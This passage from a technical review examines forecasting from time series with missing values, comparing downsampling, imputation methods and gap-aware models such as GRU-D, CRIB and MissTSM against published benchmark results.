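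The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 27.1% across six backbones, but the improvements listed for the individual backbones average about 23%. They range from 4.5% for Raindrop to 62.3% for PrimeNet, an older model that did very poorly on its own. GraFITi, the most accurate backbone, improved by 6.3%, and most of that came from one dataset. The original backbones don't downsample their input the way TimeMixer does, so these figures measure the benefit of adding time scales, not the harm of resampling.

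Downsampling can also shift values in time on a regular grid. When hourly readings are averaged over eight-hour blocks, the latest average is centred 3.5 hours before the last reading. If the temperature is rising by 1 °C an hour, this average is 3.5 °C below the latest reading. A network can learn to correct the lag for a typical rate of change, but it will forecast too low during an unusually fast rise.

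Downsampling also drops readings at some window lengths. TimeMixer rounds down when a copy has an odd number of values, so a 100-step window produces copies of 50, 25 and 12 values, and the last copy covers only 96 steps. If pooling starts with the oldest reading, as it does by default in common software, the four missing steps are the most recent ones. DPWMixer avoids this by extending the end of the series before pooling. The standard window lengths of 96, 336 and 720 steps are all divisible by eight, so the problem doesn't show up in standard benchmarks.

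Multi-scale fine-tuning of a foundation model can cause the same misalignment as channels with different sampling rates. If patches of the original series and of a downsampled copy have the same position numbers, the model processes patches from different periods as if they were simultaneous. Numbering patches by the time they cover would avoid this.

### When downsampling reduces the error

Averaging causes these biases, but it also divides the variance of independent noise by the number of readings averaged. Whether this improves a forecast depends on how quickly the signal changes.

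In the series described earlier, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock, and the total variance is 1. One linear model forecasts the next value from the latest reading, and another uses only the average of the last four readings. The table shows the lowest expected squared error each model can reach when its training data are as noisy as the data it later forecasts from.

| Noise variance | Latest reading | Average of four |
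|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

On clean data, the average is a worse input than the latest reading because it includes older values. The average becomes the better input once the noise variance exceeds about 0.29. A model that receives all four readings separately can match or beat both if it has enough data to learn the weights. Pooling is therefore most useful when the data are noisy and training examples are scarce.

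Pooling observed values also shortens gaps. If half the readings are missing at random, 6% of groups of four and 0.4% of groups of eight contain no reading. A 12-hour outage in hourly data leaves 12 consecutive cells empty in the original window but at most one in a copy made of eight-hour averages. HD-TTS, a 2024 forecaster, uses this masked downsampling to address block gaps.

Li and colleagues included HD-TTS, TimeMixer and N-HiTS in their comparison on irregular data. The table gives the MSE on four of their datasets. ReIMTS uses GraFITi as its backbone. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV are two versions of the intensive-care collection.

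| Model | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | PhysioNet | USHCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.568 | 0.294 | 0.340 | 0.218 |
| TimeMixer | 0.567 | 0.354 | 0.325 | 0.292 |
| N-HiTS | 0.583 | 0.395 | 0.384 | 0.309 |
| HD-TTS | 0.417 | 0.236 | 0.283 | 0.166 |
| ReIMTS | 0.407 | 0.179 | 0.283 | 0.166 |

TimeMixer usually beats PatchTST on clean benchmarks, but its error was 20% higher than PatchTST's on MIMIC-IV and 34% higher on USHCN. Its error was slightly lower on PhysioNet. N-HiTS did worse than PatchTST on all four datasets. These results fit the argument that ordinary pooling works poorly on irregular data, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

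HD-TTS also downsamples, yet it forecast as accurately as ReIMTS on two datasets and almost as accurately on a third. A model built for missing values can therefore downsample irregular data and still forecast accurately. On MIMIC-IV, however, the error of HD-TTS was 32% higher than that of ReIMTS. MIMIC-IV gives times to the minute, while MIMIC-III rounds them to half an hour and PhysioNet to an hour, so keeping the original times in hospital data may matter most when those times are precise.

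## Filling the gaps before forecasting

An ordinary forecaster can process a record with gaps if something else fills them first. This step is called imputation, and the method that does it is an imputer. It takes a window X and its mask M, estimates a value X̄ for every cell, and returns

X̂ = M × X + (1 − M) × X̄

Each reading stays as it was, and each empty cell receives an estimate. Spikes and stuck readings also stay, because their mask is 1.

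Nobody knows the true values in a real gap, so researchers train and test imputers by hiding some recorded readings and comparing the estimates with the hidden values. An imputer is therefore never trained on the kinds of values that go unrecorded, such as flood levels that a river gauge misses.

### How imputers work

The simplest imputers follow a fixed rule. They carry the last value forward, draw a straight line across the gap, or repeat the value from the same hour of the previous day or week.

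BRITS (2018) uses a recurrent network that predicts each step from its hidden state, then updates the state with the actual reading, or with its own prediction if the reading is missing. *TSI-Bench* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 28 imputation methods, attributes part of BRITS's accuracy to a time decay, which reduces the influence of old information. Before each update, BRITS multiplies the hidden state by exp(−max(0, wδ + b)), where δ is the time since the last reading and w and b are learned. With w = 0.1 and b = 0, a ten-hour gap shrinks the state to 37% of its size. A second network runs backwards from the end of the window, and BRITS averages the two estimates.

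SAITS (2023) fills in missing values using attention. It estimates each time step as a combination of the others. A mask on the diagonal of the attention matrix stops each step from using its own value, which the network could otherwise copy during training. A second attention block refines the estimates of the first, and learned weights combine the estimates from both blocks.

CSDI (2021) is a diffusion model. During training, it adds random noise to hidden readings and learns to remove the noise using the visible ones. To fill a gap, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Each run gives a different plausible set of values, so the spread over many runs shows how uncertain the estimates are.

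All these steps make CSDI slow. *Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster related method called MDTIM. It rounds each reading to one of a few dozen levels and puts a special symbol in every empty cell. One pass through the network then gives a probability for each level in each gap, and the estimate is the probability-weighted average of the levels. The rounding is random, so a value of 3.6 becomes level 4 in 60% of cases and level 3 in the rest, and MDTIM averages the estimates from ten such passes. On one energy test set, the larger version of MDTIM took 13 seconds, CSDI took 895 seconds, and SAITS took less than one second.

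BRITS, SAITS, CSDI and MDTIM must all be trained on data similar to the data they will fill. Two recent foundation models avoid this by treating imputation as a regression on time. TabPFN-TS turns the window into a table with one row per time step and columns for the position in time and the sines and cosines of daily and weekly cycles. A transformer pretrained on synthetic tables takes the rows with readings as examples and predicts the values in the other rows, without changing its weights. MoTM uses pretrained networks to turn each time into a long list of features, then fits a linear regression from these features to the readings in the window. Since time is an input, neither model needs a regular grid.

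### Accuracy of the estimates

Du and colleagues found no method that was best in every test. The table shows the MAE of the estimates on four of their eight datasets, with 10% of the readings removed at scattered points.

| Imputer | Beijing air quality | ETTh1 | Electricity | PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel average | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.708 |
| Last value carried forward | 0.188 | 0.315 | 0.104 | 0.449 |
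| Straight line | 0.112 | 0.197 | 0.065 | 0.366 |
| BRITS | 0.127 | 0.145 | 0.971 | 0.297 |
| SAITS | 0.155 | 0.144 | 1.377 | 0.257 |
| CSDI | 0.102 | 0.151 | 1.483 | 0.252 |

Linear interpolation had the lowest error of all methods on three of the eight datasets. On the electricity data, the three neural imputers did worse than filling gaps with the channel average, even with tuned settings. Linear interpolation works well for scattered gaps because there is nearly always a reading close by on both sides.

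*Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on 33 datasets that neither foundation model, TabPFN-TS or MoTM, had seen. The researchers cut the test data into four-week windows and removed either 50% or 70% of the readings at random, or two or four whole days. This gave about 1.3 million windows to fill. MAE averaged over the four patterns was 0.293 for TabPFN-TS, 0.371 for MoTM, 0.386 for SAITS, 0.506 for straight-line interpolation and 0.664 for CSDI.

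The lead of TabPFN-TS is convincing, partly because the researchers who tested it had developed its rival, MoTM. The gap between MoTM and SAITS is unconvincing because SAITS had a slightly better average rank. The trained imputers also ran with default settings, which may explain part of CSDI's high error. TabPFN-TS depends heavily on its daily and weekly features, which suit the test data, recorded at intervals of five minutes to an hour. It is also slow, taking about a second on a high-end graphics processor to fill 672 steps, or four weeks of hourly data. A million such windows would take almost 12 days, while MoTM can be up to 100 times faster.

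These are all errors in the estimates themselves. A lower error doesn't automatically mean a better forecast.

### Why poor estimates can be good enough

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, prove that with unlimited data, almost any imputer can lead to the best possible predictions. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The target is a function of the complete inputs plus noise, and the noise averages zero whatever the observed values and the mask.
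- The inputs vary continuously and have finite variance.
- The imputer computes its estimates as a smooth function of the observed values. It may use a different function for each pattern of gaps.
- The predictor learns from the imputed data and is flexible enough to approach the lowest possible error for any distribution as the data grow.

The result holds for every cause of missing values, including values missing not at random. "Almost any" excludes special cases in which the estimates for different patterns of gaps overlap.

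The proof works because imputed data can reveal where the gaps were. If there are two inputs, a and b, and the imputer fills in b = φ(a) whenever b is missing, all the filled points lie on one curve. A pair of real readings has zero probability of falling exactly on that curve, so a flexible enough predictor can recognise the filled points and treat them differently. It doesn't matter much whether φ(a) is a good estimate of b.

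Such a predictor may be very hard to learn, however. Suppose a turbine's power is the cube of the wind speed, in suitable units, and one speed reading is missing. Judging from the other readings, the speed was 4 or 8 m/s with equal probability, so the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 6 m/s. The power was either 64 or 512, so the best prediction is their average, 288. But a real speed of 6 m/s would give a power of 216. The best predictor must therefore output 288 at the filled value of 6 m/s and about 216 for real readings just above or below 6 m/s.

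Le Morvan and colleagues show that this is a general problem. If the imputer fills in the expected value and some rows are complete, the best predictor has such jumps unless the function for complete data is already optimal. Neural networks are continuous, so they can only approximate a jump. Changing the estimate can help. For example, filling in 6.6 m/s instead of 6 gives the right power from the original formula, because 6.6³ is about 288, even though 6 is the more accurate estimate of the wind speed. But sometimes the adjusted estimates need jumps too.

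Linear functions don't have this problem, because averaging a linear function's outputs gives the same result as applying the function to the average input. If the best forecast from complete data is linear, filling gaps with expected values and keeping the same weights is optimal.

The number of gap patterns also makes learning harder. With d inputs there are 2^d patterns, each with its own best prediction rule. A window of 96 values has about 8 × 10²⁸ patterns, so any training set will lack nearly all of them.

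The jumps did less harm in the simulations than one might expect from the theory. Le Morvan and colleagues simulated 100,000 training rows with 50 inputs, half of them missing. An ordinary neural network that received the expected values came close to the best possible accuracy in every setting, but those values were calculated from the simulation's formula, which a real user wouldn't have. Among the imputation methods a real user could apply, the most accurate was a network that learned imputation and prediction together. When values were missing not at random, adding the mask to the inputs clearly improved the predictions from simpler imputers.

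### Diminishing returns

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, measured how much predictions on real data improve when imputation is more accurate. They removed 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 tables, filled the gaps with four imputers of very different quality and trained three kinds of predictor on the results. They measured the accuracy of both the imputed values and the predictions by R², the share of variance explained.

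Raising the imputation R² by 0.1 typically raised the prediction R² by 0.01 or less. The effect was even smaller for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees and the strongest predictor in the study. At a missing rate of 50%, the best imputer had an imputation R² about 0.3 higher than the average imputer, but it raised the prediction R² by less than 0.01. In a further test with values missing not at random, better imputation helped even less.

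Adding the mask usually improved predictions, even though the gaps were completely random and the mask contained no information about the target. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that the mask works as a switch that lets the network produce the jumps described above. When they shuffled the mask's columns, so that it gave the number of gaps but not their positions, the mask made the two neural networks less accurate and did not change XGBoost's accuracy.

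Both papers concern tabular prediction, where each row is a separate case, such as one patient. A forecasting window can serve as a row, but three differences limit how far the results apply to forecasting. Neighbouring values in a series are strongly correlated, so an imputer often has much better information than in a table. Forecast targets come from the same faulty record as the inputs, while the theorem assumes that every training target is a real observation. Finally, the theorem requires the predictor to be trained on imputed data with the same kinds of gap as the data it will be used on, so it doesn't cover a forecaster trained on complete data.

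### Evidence that better imputation improves forecasts

Du and colleagues removed half the readings from ETTh1 at scattered points, filled the gaps with each imputer and tested three forecasters on the filled data. The choice of imputer clearly affected the forecasts. XGBoost can accept gaps directly, but it forecast better after a Transformer had filled them.

This shows that imputation can help, but a regression task on the same dataset gives reason to doubt that the most accurate imputer helps most. The table compares the MAE of five imputers' estimates with the MAE of three models that used the filled data. MRNN is an older recurrent imputer.

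| Imputer | Estimates, 10% missing | XGBoost, 50% missing | Recurrent network, 50% missing | Transformer, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel average | 0.737 | 1.431 | 1.512 | 1.627 |
| Straight line | 0.197 | 1.393 | 1.453 | 1.525 |
| BRITS | 0.145 | 1.177 | 1.371 | 1.364 |
| SAITS | 0.144 | 1.175 | 1.402 | 1.401 |
| MRNN | 0.789 | 1.070 | 1.250 | 1.379 |

MRNN's estimates of the missing values were less accurate than the channel average, yet XGBoost and the recurrent network had their lowest errors in the benchmark when they used those estimates. The comparison isn't exact because the missing rates differ between the columns, but an imputer's accuracy rank was still a poor guide to its usefulness here.

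Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for accurate imputation. They trained PatchTST on complete energy data, froze its weights and then gave it 48-step windows that SAITS, CSDI or MDTIM had filled. The forecaster and the task were the same each time, so only the estimates could cause a difference. At the shortest horizon, the forecast MAE was 0.187 with SAITS, 0.171 with CSDI and 0.138 with MDTIM. At the longest, 12 steps, it was 0.254, 0.237 and 0.200. MDTIM's forecasts were thus 21% to 26% better than those with SAITS. (The paper's text gives the range as 19% to 26%, which doesn't match its own table.)

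The forecasts improved much less than the estimates of the missing values did. On the same dataset, with 30% of values missing at scattered points, MDTIM's estimates had an MAE of 0.044, 75% lower than SAITS's 0.177. CSDI's estimates were 47% better than SAITS's, but its forecasts were only 7% to 9% better. The forecasting test covers a single dataset and doesn't include straight-line interpolation. It also doesn't include forecasts from complete windows, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining error came from the gaps.

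### Evidence against

In *Task-oriented Time Series Imputation Evaluation via Generalized Representers*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) construct an example in which the less accurate estimates of the missing values give the better forecast. They made two incomplete versions of an electricity-demand series, filled the gaps in both and trained a small network on each.

| | Readings kept | Filling method | MSE of the estimates | MSE of the forecast |
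|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | two of every four | straight line plus random noise | 0.104 | 0.114 |
| Version 2 | two of every six | straight line | 0.058 | 0.140 |

In the example, the first version keeps half of the true readings and the second keeps only a third, so the example doesn't compare two imputers on the same gaps. The extra readings alone could explain the first version's better forecast.

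It does illustrate, though, that the kind of error matters as well as its size. If the paper's figure of 0.3 is the standard deviation of the noise, the noise accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.104. This noise is almost purely random, and random errors in the training targets largely average out. The straight lines across the longer gaps in the second version flatten peaks the same way every time, so a network will learn to forecast flatter peaks.

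The paper's main experiment is more realistic but has a different limitation. The researchers removed 40% of the values from the training targets of six datasets, in blocks of 2 to 120 hours, and trained DLinear on targets filled by eight imputers. Filling the gaps with an average gave the best forecasts on four of the six datasets. On one air-quality dataset, the forecast MSE was 0.151 with the average and 0.501 with SAITS. However, the researchers always filled gaps in the training inputs with averages. As they point out, this favours average-filled targets, so the result doesn't show that averages are generally the best choice.

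### Frozen and retrained forecasters

The studies disagree partly because some forecasters could adapt to the filled-in values and others could not. To see how much this matters, suppose the last twelve readings before the forecast origin are always missing from the earlier hourly series, in which the correlation is multiplied by 0.95 with each hour of separation. A frozen forecaster has learned from complete data to multiply the latest value by 0.95. A retrained one has learned from windows with the same gap and can also use the last real reading. Errors are given as shares of the series' variance.

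| Estimate of the latest value | Error of the estimate | Frozen forecaster | Retrained forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Last reading carried forward | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Expected value | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The frozen forecaster benefits from every improvement in the estimate, but the retrained one reaches the same error with all three because it learns how much weight to give an old reading. This agrees with the theorem of Le Morvan and colleagues and with the small gains in the tabular study, where every predictor learned from imputed data. Kim and colleagues used a frozen forecaster, the case in which imputation accuracy should matter most.

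Real gaps vary in length and position, so a retrained forecaster can't learn one correction that fits them all perfectly. Better estimates of the missing values should still help somewhat, as should a mask showing which values were filled in.

Gaps in the training targets need different treatment because the forecaster learns to reproduce the values used to fill them. Suppose 40% of the targets at the daily peak are missing and the imputer's estimates are 10% too low. Training with MSE then makes forecasts 0.4 × 10% = 4% too low at every peak, however flexible the network is. Random errors largely average out, so an imputer for targets should above all avoid systematic errors, even if its estimates are less accurate on average.

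These differences reconcile most of the evidence. Accurate estimates matter a lot for a frozen forecaster and less for a retrained one, and when the estimates are used as targets, their bias matters more than their average error. The differences don't explain why MRNN's poor estimates worked so well in *TSI-Bench*. Testing the same imputers on the same gaps with both a frozen and a retrained forecaster would settle the matter more directly, but no study has done this yet.

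### Choosing estimates by their effect on the forecast

Wang and colleagues propose choosing between two imputers for each missing target, based on which estimate leads to better forecasts. Doing this exactly requires changing one target, retraining the forecaster and measuring its error on validation data. In one test, retraining 8,760 models, one for each training window, took more than 48 hours.

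Their shortcut estimates the benefit of replacing the current value a with an alternative b as

gain ≈ g × (a − b)

Here g is the amount by which the validation error would rise if that target rose by one unit. If g is positive, the target makes the forecasts too high, and a lower alternative gives a positive gain. To find g without retraining, the method compares the forecaster's gradients on the training window with those on the validation windows. A target has a large influence on a validation forecast if the forecast of that target and the validation forecast depend on the same weights in a similar way. This calculation took 46 seconds for a small neural network and 10 seconds for DLinear.

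The researchers started with targets filled with averages and switched to SAITS's estimates only for the 10% of steps with the largest gains. Compared with using averages throughout, this reduced the forecast MSE by 15% on electricity, by about 5% on road traffic and on electricity demand from a forecasting competition, and by about 1% or less on the other three datasets. The reduction on electricity grew to 30% when 60% of the values were missing.

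The method needs reliable validation data. If sensors miss the same peaks in the validation data as in the training data, the choice of estimates will be biased too. The main comparison also leaves out the masked loss, which doesn't require imputing missing targets.

### Estimates that contain the future

BRITS, SAITS, CSDI and linear interpolation all fill a gap using readings from both sides of it. This is legitimate inside the input window. But as with interpolation onto a grid, filling the whole record before cutting it into windows leaks future readings into the estimates.

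For the twelve-hour gap in the hourly series, an imputer that uses only past readings estimates the latest value with an error of 0.71. The error falls to 0.09 if the imputer can also use the next hour's reading, which is the value to be forecast. The frozen forecaster's error then drops from 0.74 to 0.013, far below 0.10, the lowest possible with complete inputs. A retrained forecaster could do even better by working out the target from the estimate. In real use, the next reading doesn't exist yet, so the forecast error returns to at least 0.74.

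Training on windows filled in this way harms the forecaster even if the test is fair. The forecaster learns to rely too heavily on the latest values, because they are more accurate in training than in use.

A milder form of leakage comes from fitting the imputer to test data. Le Morvan and Varoquaux criticise earlier benchmarks for fitting imputers to the training and test rows together. They also criticise a study that fitted a separate imputer to each set, because the predictor is then trained on one kind of estimate and used on another. The safe procedure is to fit the imputer on the training period alone and then fill each window using only data up to its forecast origin.

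Even without leakage, the usual accuracy scores overstate how well an imputer fills the end of the window. Most readings hidden for a test have observed readings after them, but a gap that reaches the forecast origin has none. Linear interpolation then has no second point, and the implementation of Le Naour and colleagues carries the last value forward instead. An imputer can therefore have a low average error and still do badly on the values that matter most to the forecast.

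### Guesses treated as readings

A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. In the example with the twelve-hour gap, suppose the series is normally distributed and the forecaster also outputs a 95% interval. A frozen forecaster that treats the expected value as a real reading calculates its interval from an error variance of 0.10, so the interval extends 0.61 standard deviations either side of the forecast. The actual error variance is 0.74, so the interval contains the true value only 52% of the time.

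Multiple imputation corrects this. The user draws many plausible values for the gap, makes a forecast from each and combines the results. In the example, the spread between the draws adds 0.95² × 0.71 = 0.64 to the variance of 0.10, which gives the correct total of 0.74. The average forecast over many draws is also as accurate as the forecast from the expected value. A forecast from one draw is much worse, with an error of 1.38, so forecasts that use CSDI should combine several runs.

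The newer imputers estimate uncertainty better than CSDI does. On transformer data with 30% of values missing, Kim and colleagues report a CRPS (lower is better) of 0.086 for MDTIM and 0.112 for CSDI. On eleven datasets, Le Naour and colleagues found an average quantile error of 0.241 for TabPFN-TS, 0.316 for MoTM and 0.453 for CSDI.

These scores assess each missing value separately, which isn't enough for multiple imputation. Errors within a gap are usually correlated, so if one estimate is too high, its neighbours probably are too. Drawing each value independently would make the errors cancel when the forecaster averages over the gap, and the interval would again be too narrow. CSDI draws all the missing values in a window together, so it can preserve this correlation. The forecasting tests above score only point forecasts, so it is still unclear whether CSDI's draws lead to reliable forecast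 intervals.

### Long gaps

All imputers have fewer nearby readings to use in the middle of a long gap. Du and colleagues found that blocks of missing values generally led to larger errors than scattered ones. In tests by Le Naour and colleagues, linear interpolation remained competitive with the foundation models when 50% or 70% of the readings were missing at random, but was far less accurate than they were when whole days were missing.

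MDTIM seems to handle blocks of missing values well, but its test may not have included long ones. Its MAE on the energy data was slightly lower with 70% of values missing in blocks (0.082) than with 70% missing at scattered points (0.085), which suggests that the blocks were short.

Filling a long gap well requires a regular cycle in the data or another source of information. Le Naour and colleagues tested this on French electricity data with two whole days missing. For national demand, which follows a strong daily pattern, the foundation model TabPFN-TS had an MAE of 0.146, and adding the temperature hardly changed it. For wind power, which has no such pattern, the MAE was 0.470, but it fell to 0.275 when the model also received the wind speed. A linear regression on wind speed alone reached 0.321, which was better than TabPFN-TS without wind speed.

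When a long gap reaches the forecast origin, filling it is a forecasting problem. The imputer has to predict the missing stretch from the readings before it, and the forecaster then continues from those predictions as if they were real readings. The imputer can use patterns learned from other series or readings from other channels, but it can't recover the lost readings. A forecaster that accepts gaps can instead predict the horizon from the last real readings.

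## Forecasting from incomplete inputs without filling them first

A forecaster can also take an incomplete window as input and learn to handle the gaps. The network still needs a number in every cell, so zeros usually replace the missing values, but no separate step estimates what the sensor would have recorded.

### The mask as an input

The simplest method is to give the network the values along with a mask that marks which ones are missing. Suppose half the readings are missing at random and replaced with zeros in the hourly series where readings one hour apart have a correlation of 0.95. A linear model that forecasts the next hour from only the last two values must use the same two weights for every window, and its mean squared error is 0.42 of the series' variance. With the mask, a network can use different weights for each pattern of gaps.

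| Latest reading | Earlier reading | Best forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present or missing | 0.95 × latest | 0.10 |
| missing | present | 0.90 × earlier | 0.19 |
| missing | missing | series average | 1.00 |

Half of all windows contain the latest reading, a quarter contain only the earlier one and a quarter contain neither, so the average error is 0.35. On complete data, the same network's error is 0.10, compared with 0.21 for the fixed weights. A network with a mask can therefore suit several missing rates at once. If the network also outputs a range, it can learn to widen it when the latest reading is missing.

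The mask doesn't help a purely linear forecaster in this example. A weight on a mask cell only adds a constant to the forecast when the corresponding reading is present. It can't change the weight on another reading, so the network needs at least one non-linear layer.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of adding the true mask and the gap lengths to the inputs of their model, Timeflies. They used five complete datasets with half the values removed at random. The versions with and without these inputs both normalised with observed values only. Adding the inputs lowered MAE from 0.550 to 0.539, or 2%.

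The mask can help much more when the gaps are informative. Suppose the temperature sensor that cuts out above 12 °C is in a building whose electricity meter always works. The temperature averages 10 °C overall but 13 °C during the gaps. A model that forecasts electricity use for cooling can learn that a gap means a high temperature. An imputer trained on the recorded temperatures can't learn this, because none of them exceeds 12 °C.

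This learned association makes forecasts worse if the cause of the gaps changes. If an engineer replaces the sensor and the remaining gaps come from lost radio packets, the average temperature during a gap is 10 °C. The model still forecasts cooling demand as if the average were 13 °C, and its input contains no sign of the error.

### GRU-D and decaying values

GRU-D (2018) is the classic model of this kind. It comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, and adapts the gated recurrent unit to data with gaps. In place of a missing value, it uses a mixture of the channel's last reading and its average:

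estimate = γ × last reading + (1 − γ) × average

γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

This is the same time decay as in BRITS, with w and b learned for each channel. Suppose the average is 22 °C, the last reading was 28 °C, w = 0.1 and b = 0. The estimate is 26.9 °C after two hours, 24.2 °C after ten and 22.5 °C after a full day. A negative b delays the decay, so with b = −0.5 the estimate stays at 28 °C for the first five hours.

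GRU-D also shrinks its hidden state during gaps and feeds its gates the mask, which marks each input as a reading or an estimate. It technically fills the gaps, but it learns how to do so only from the final prediction error.

For the hourly series with a correlation of 0.95, this rule can give exactly the expected value given the last reading, because setting w = 0.051 makes γ equal to 0.95 to the power δ. The rule suits a series with a strong daily cycle less well, because yesterday's reading at the same hour would be a better guide than the average. It also prolongs errors. The last greenhouse temperature before the outage is the false 58 °C, so the estimate at hour 4 would still be 52 °C.

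### Training imputation and forecasting together

In joint training, one network, or two connected ones, estimates the missing values in the input window and forecasts the horizon. The training loss adds an explicit penalty for wrong estimates to the forecast error, and both errors adjust the same weights. The forecast error can then correct estimates that would make the forecast worse.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *An End-to-End Time Series Model for Simultaneous Imputation and Forecast*, designed such a system for cases like a chemical reactor, where temperature and pressure are easy to measure but product quality is not. One network estimates quality from the other variables at the same moment. A second takes those variables and the estimated quality, then outputs the whole window and the horizon. The loss, apart from a term that regularises the weights, is

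Σ M (quality − estimate)² + Σ M (value − output)²

The mask M limits both sums to recorded values. The second network never receives the recorded quality, so it can't copy that value, but it can copy the other variables wherever they are present.

Tran and colleagues report a much lower imputation error than SAITS on electricity data, with an MAE of 0.194 against 0.763 when 20% of values are missing. The comparison is probably uneven, because they computed their errors over the complete test data, while SAITS's published errors cover only hidden values. Their error also grows almost in proportion to the missing rate, as it would if the average included visible values with little or no error. Dividing it by the missing rate gives 0.8 to 1.2 at every rate, which is no better than SAITS.

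### The objection to learned imputation

*Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* argues that filling gaps often makes forecasts worse. The true values in real gaps are unknown, so an imputer guided only by forecast error can distort the data. In an example using PEMS-BAY, a record of 325 road sensors, with 40% of values missing, the filled values had a different distribution from the originals, and the correlations between sensors were wrong.

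But distorted estimates don't necessarily harm a forecast. In the earlier wind-turbine example, filling in 6.6 m/s gave a better power forecast than the more accurate 6 m/s. The argument for forecasting without filling first therefore depends on the forecasting results.

The paper's own method, CRIB, has no imputation step. It cuts each channel's 24-step window into three patches, turns each patch into a vector with a small convolutional network, and applies attention across all patches from all channels. Where a patch has few readings, the model can use information from another sensor or an earlier period. The equations contain no mask input, and missing values seem to enter as zeros, which in normalised data amounts to filling them with the average.

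Training adds two penalties to the forecast error:

- **Consistency.** A second copy of each window has a further 10% of its observed points set to zero and noise added to the rest. The penalty is the squared difference between the vectors that the network computes from the two copies.
- **Compactness.** This penalty discourages the vectors from retaining details of the input that don't help the forecast, an idea called the information bottleneck.

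The paper calls the bottleneck the foundation of the model but gives weak evidence for this. The test that removes the bottleneck also removes the forecast error from training, which would ruin any model. The compactness penalty has a default weight of one millionth, and making that weight 10,000 times smaller hardly changed the errors on ETTh1.

The experiments used a 24-step horizon and removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 70% of values at scattered points. TimesNet filled the gaps in the versions that used imputation. The table gives the MAE averaged over the four rates.

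| Dataset | CRIB | iTransformer, unfilled | iTransformer, filled | TimeXer, unfilled | TimeXer, filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | 0.093 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| METR-LA (road traffic) | 0.262 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.321 | 0.298 |
| ETTh1 | 0.256 | 0.342 | 0.419 | 0.314 | 0.347 |
| Electricity | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.083 |

CRIB had the lowest error on all four datasets, by 4% to 18%. The paper reports an average improvement of 18%, but the improvements in its main table average 11% for MAE and 16% for MSE.

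CRIB's lead on ETTh1 is doubtful. In the tests that varied CRIB's settings, the default settings gave errors of 0.237, 0.274, 0.337 and 0.403 at the four missing rates, for an average of 0.313, almost the same as TimeXer's 0.314.

Across seven forecasters and four datasets, filling the gaps raised MAE in 21 of 28 cases. But the researchers trained the imputer, TimesNet, with only 10% of values hidden and then used it on data with up to 70% missing. On the electricity data, PatchTST's error with filled inputs fell from 0.143 at 20% missing to 0.067 at 70%. More missing data shouldn't improve forecasts, so the imputer's set-up probably caused part of the increase in error. TimesNet was also trained on hidden readings whose true values were known, so these results don't test the objection to imputers trained only on forecast error.

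A test on air-quality data with natural gaps is fairer in one respect, because the researchers matched the imputer's training to the data's missing rate of about 10%. All eleven models did worse on the filled data. PatchTST's MAE rose from 0.627 to 0.666, and CRIB's from 0.555 to 0.616. However, the imputer also filled in missing training targets, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of filling the inputs.

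The paper also reports that modern forecasters given data with unfilled gaps beat older models built for missing values. On PEMS-BAY, PatchTST had an MAE of 0.129 and BiTGraph 0.413. BiTGraph's error barely changed between 20% missing (0.403) and 70% missing (0.420), so the gaps can't be the main reason its error was high. On electricity, though, BRITS (0.035) and PatchTST (0.036) were almost equal.

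### Attention over observed values only

In *Masking the Gaps*, Neog, Daw and colleagues (2025) exclude missing values from the computation instead of replacing them with zeros. Their model, MissTSM, turns each reading into its own vector. At each time step, attention then combines the vectors of the channels that have a reading.

Suppose three channels have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first channel is missing, the model adds a large negative number to its score. This reduces its weight to zero, so its placeholder vector has no effect, and the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The method fails when every channel is missing at once, as in a power cut. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so by the paper's formula the model averages meaningless placeholder vectors.

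Neog and colleagues compared MissTSM with five forecasters that received filled data. They removed 60% of values at random, or 70% with a removal probability that rose and fell periodically. The table compares MissTSM with PatchTST by MSE, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. A spline is a smooth curve through the observed points.

| Dataset | Gaps | MissTSM | PatchTST, spline | PatchTST, SAITS |
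|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | none | 0.278 | 0.330 | – |
| ETTh2 | 60% random | 0.279 | 0.345 | 0.449 |
| ETTh2 | 70% periodic | 0.291 | 0.381 | 0.609 |
| ETTm2 | none | 0.241 | 0.257 | – |
| ETTm2 | 60% random | 0.272 | 0.265 | 0.390 |
| ETTm2 | 70% periodic | 0.274 | 0.269 | 0.475 |
| Weather | none | 0.238 | 0.229 | – |
| Weather | 60% random | 0.257 | 0.256 | 0.246 |
| Weather | 70% periodic | 0.290 | 0.255 | 0.245 |

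MissTSM clearly beats PatchTST with a spline only on ETTh2, where it already leads by 16% without gaps. It roughly matches PatchTST with a spline on ETTm2 and on the weather data with random gaps, but is 14% worse on the weather data with periodic gaps. Over all datasets and horizons, PatchTST with a spline has the better average rank, at 2.1 against 2.7 for random gaps and 2.4 against 4.1 for periodic gaps.

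The choice of imputer affected error more than the decision to impute. On ETTh2 with random gaps, PatchTST's error was 30% higher with SAITS than with a spline, while on the weather data SAITS was slightly better. MissTSM does not need an imputer, and on ETTh2 it has about a third as many weights as PatchTST.

### One model for many missing rates

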